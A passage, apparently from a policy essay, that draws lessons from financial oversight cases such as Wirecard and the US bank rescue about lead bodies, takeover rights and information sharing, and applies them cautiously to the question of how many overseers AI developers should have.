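Naming a lead body had limited benefits. Germany had named one for every stage, yet its lead body spent more than a year on Wirecard without finding the fraud. In the pandemic dispute, the Justice Department's ruling settled who was in charge, but only by excluding an investigator who was willing to do the work. Miller's proposed task force, with the Treasury's inspector general leading and Miller's staff helping, might have worked better, but nobody tried it.

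The evidence is clearer that a right to take over is of little use to a body that cannot see the first body's files. BaFin had the legal power to take over but did not use it during the examination. It is much less certain that an earlier takeover would have caught Wirecard, since BaFin itself lacked the powers for a full fraud investigation. The condition for taking over should probably be something the second body can observe from outside, such as a missed deadline or an unanswered question, rather than "substantial doubts", which would require it to judge work it has not read.

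A duty to share works best when the law specifies what must go to whom. Under *12 USC 5226*, part of the bank-rescue law, GAO had to send its reports to the special inspector general as well as to Congress. The special inspector general had to send reports to the panel, so nobody had to decide each time whether sharing was appropriate. General promises to consult look weaker. Germany's failed against secrecy laws, and Canada's has not yet been tested in a serious public dispute. This comparison is only suggestive, because the American overseers were also examining a programme that Congress and the press watched every day.

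Sharing data produced the most concrete result, the 69,323 suspicious numbers. It helped because investigators could use the centre without giving up their own cases, so they had little reason to resist it. A body that fears losing work to a rival, as Miller did, has good reason to withhold its evidence.

These cases are not enough to settle how many overseers AI developers should have. The bank rescue had four overseers and the German system two, but the overseers also differed in their powers, their budgets and the honesty of the people they watched. With only one case of each kind, the effect of the number of overseers can't be separated from the effects of those other differences. The tests with planted flaws suggested earlier would give better evidence.
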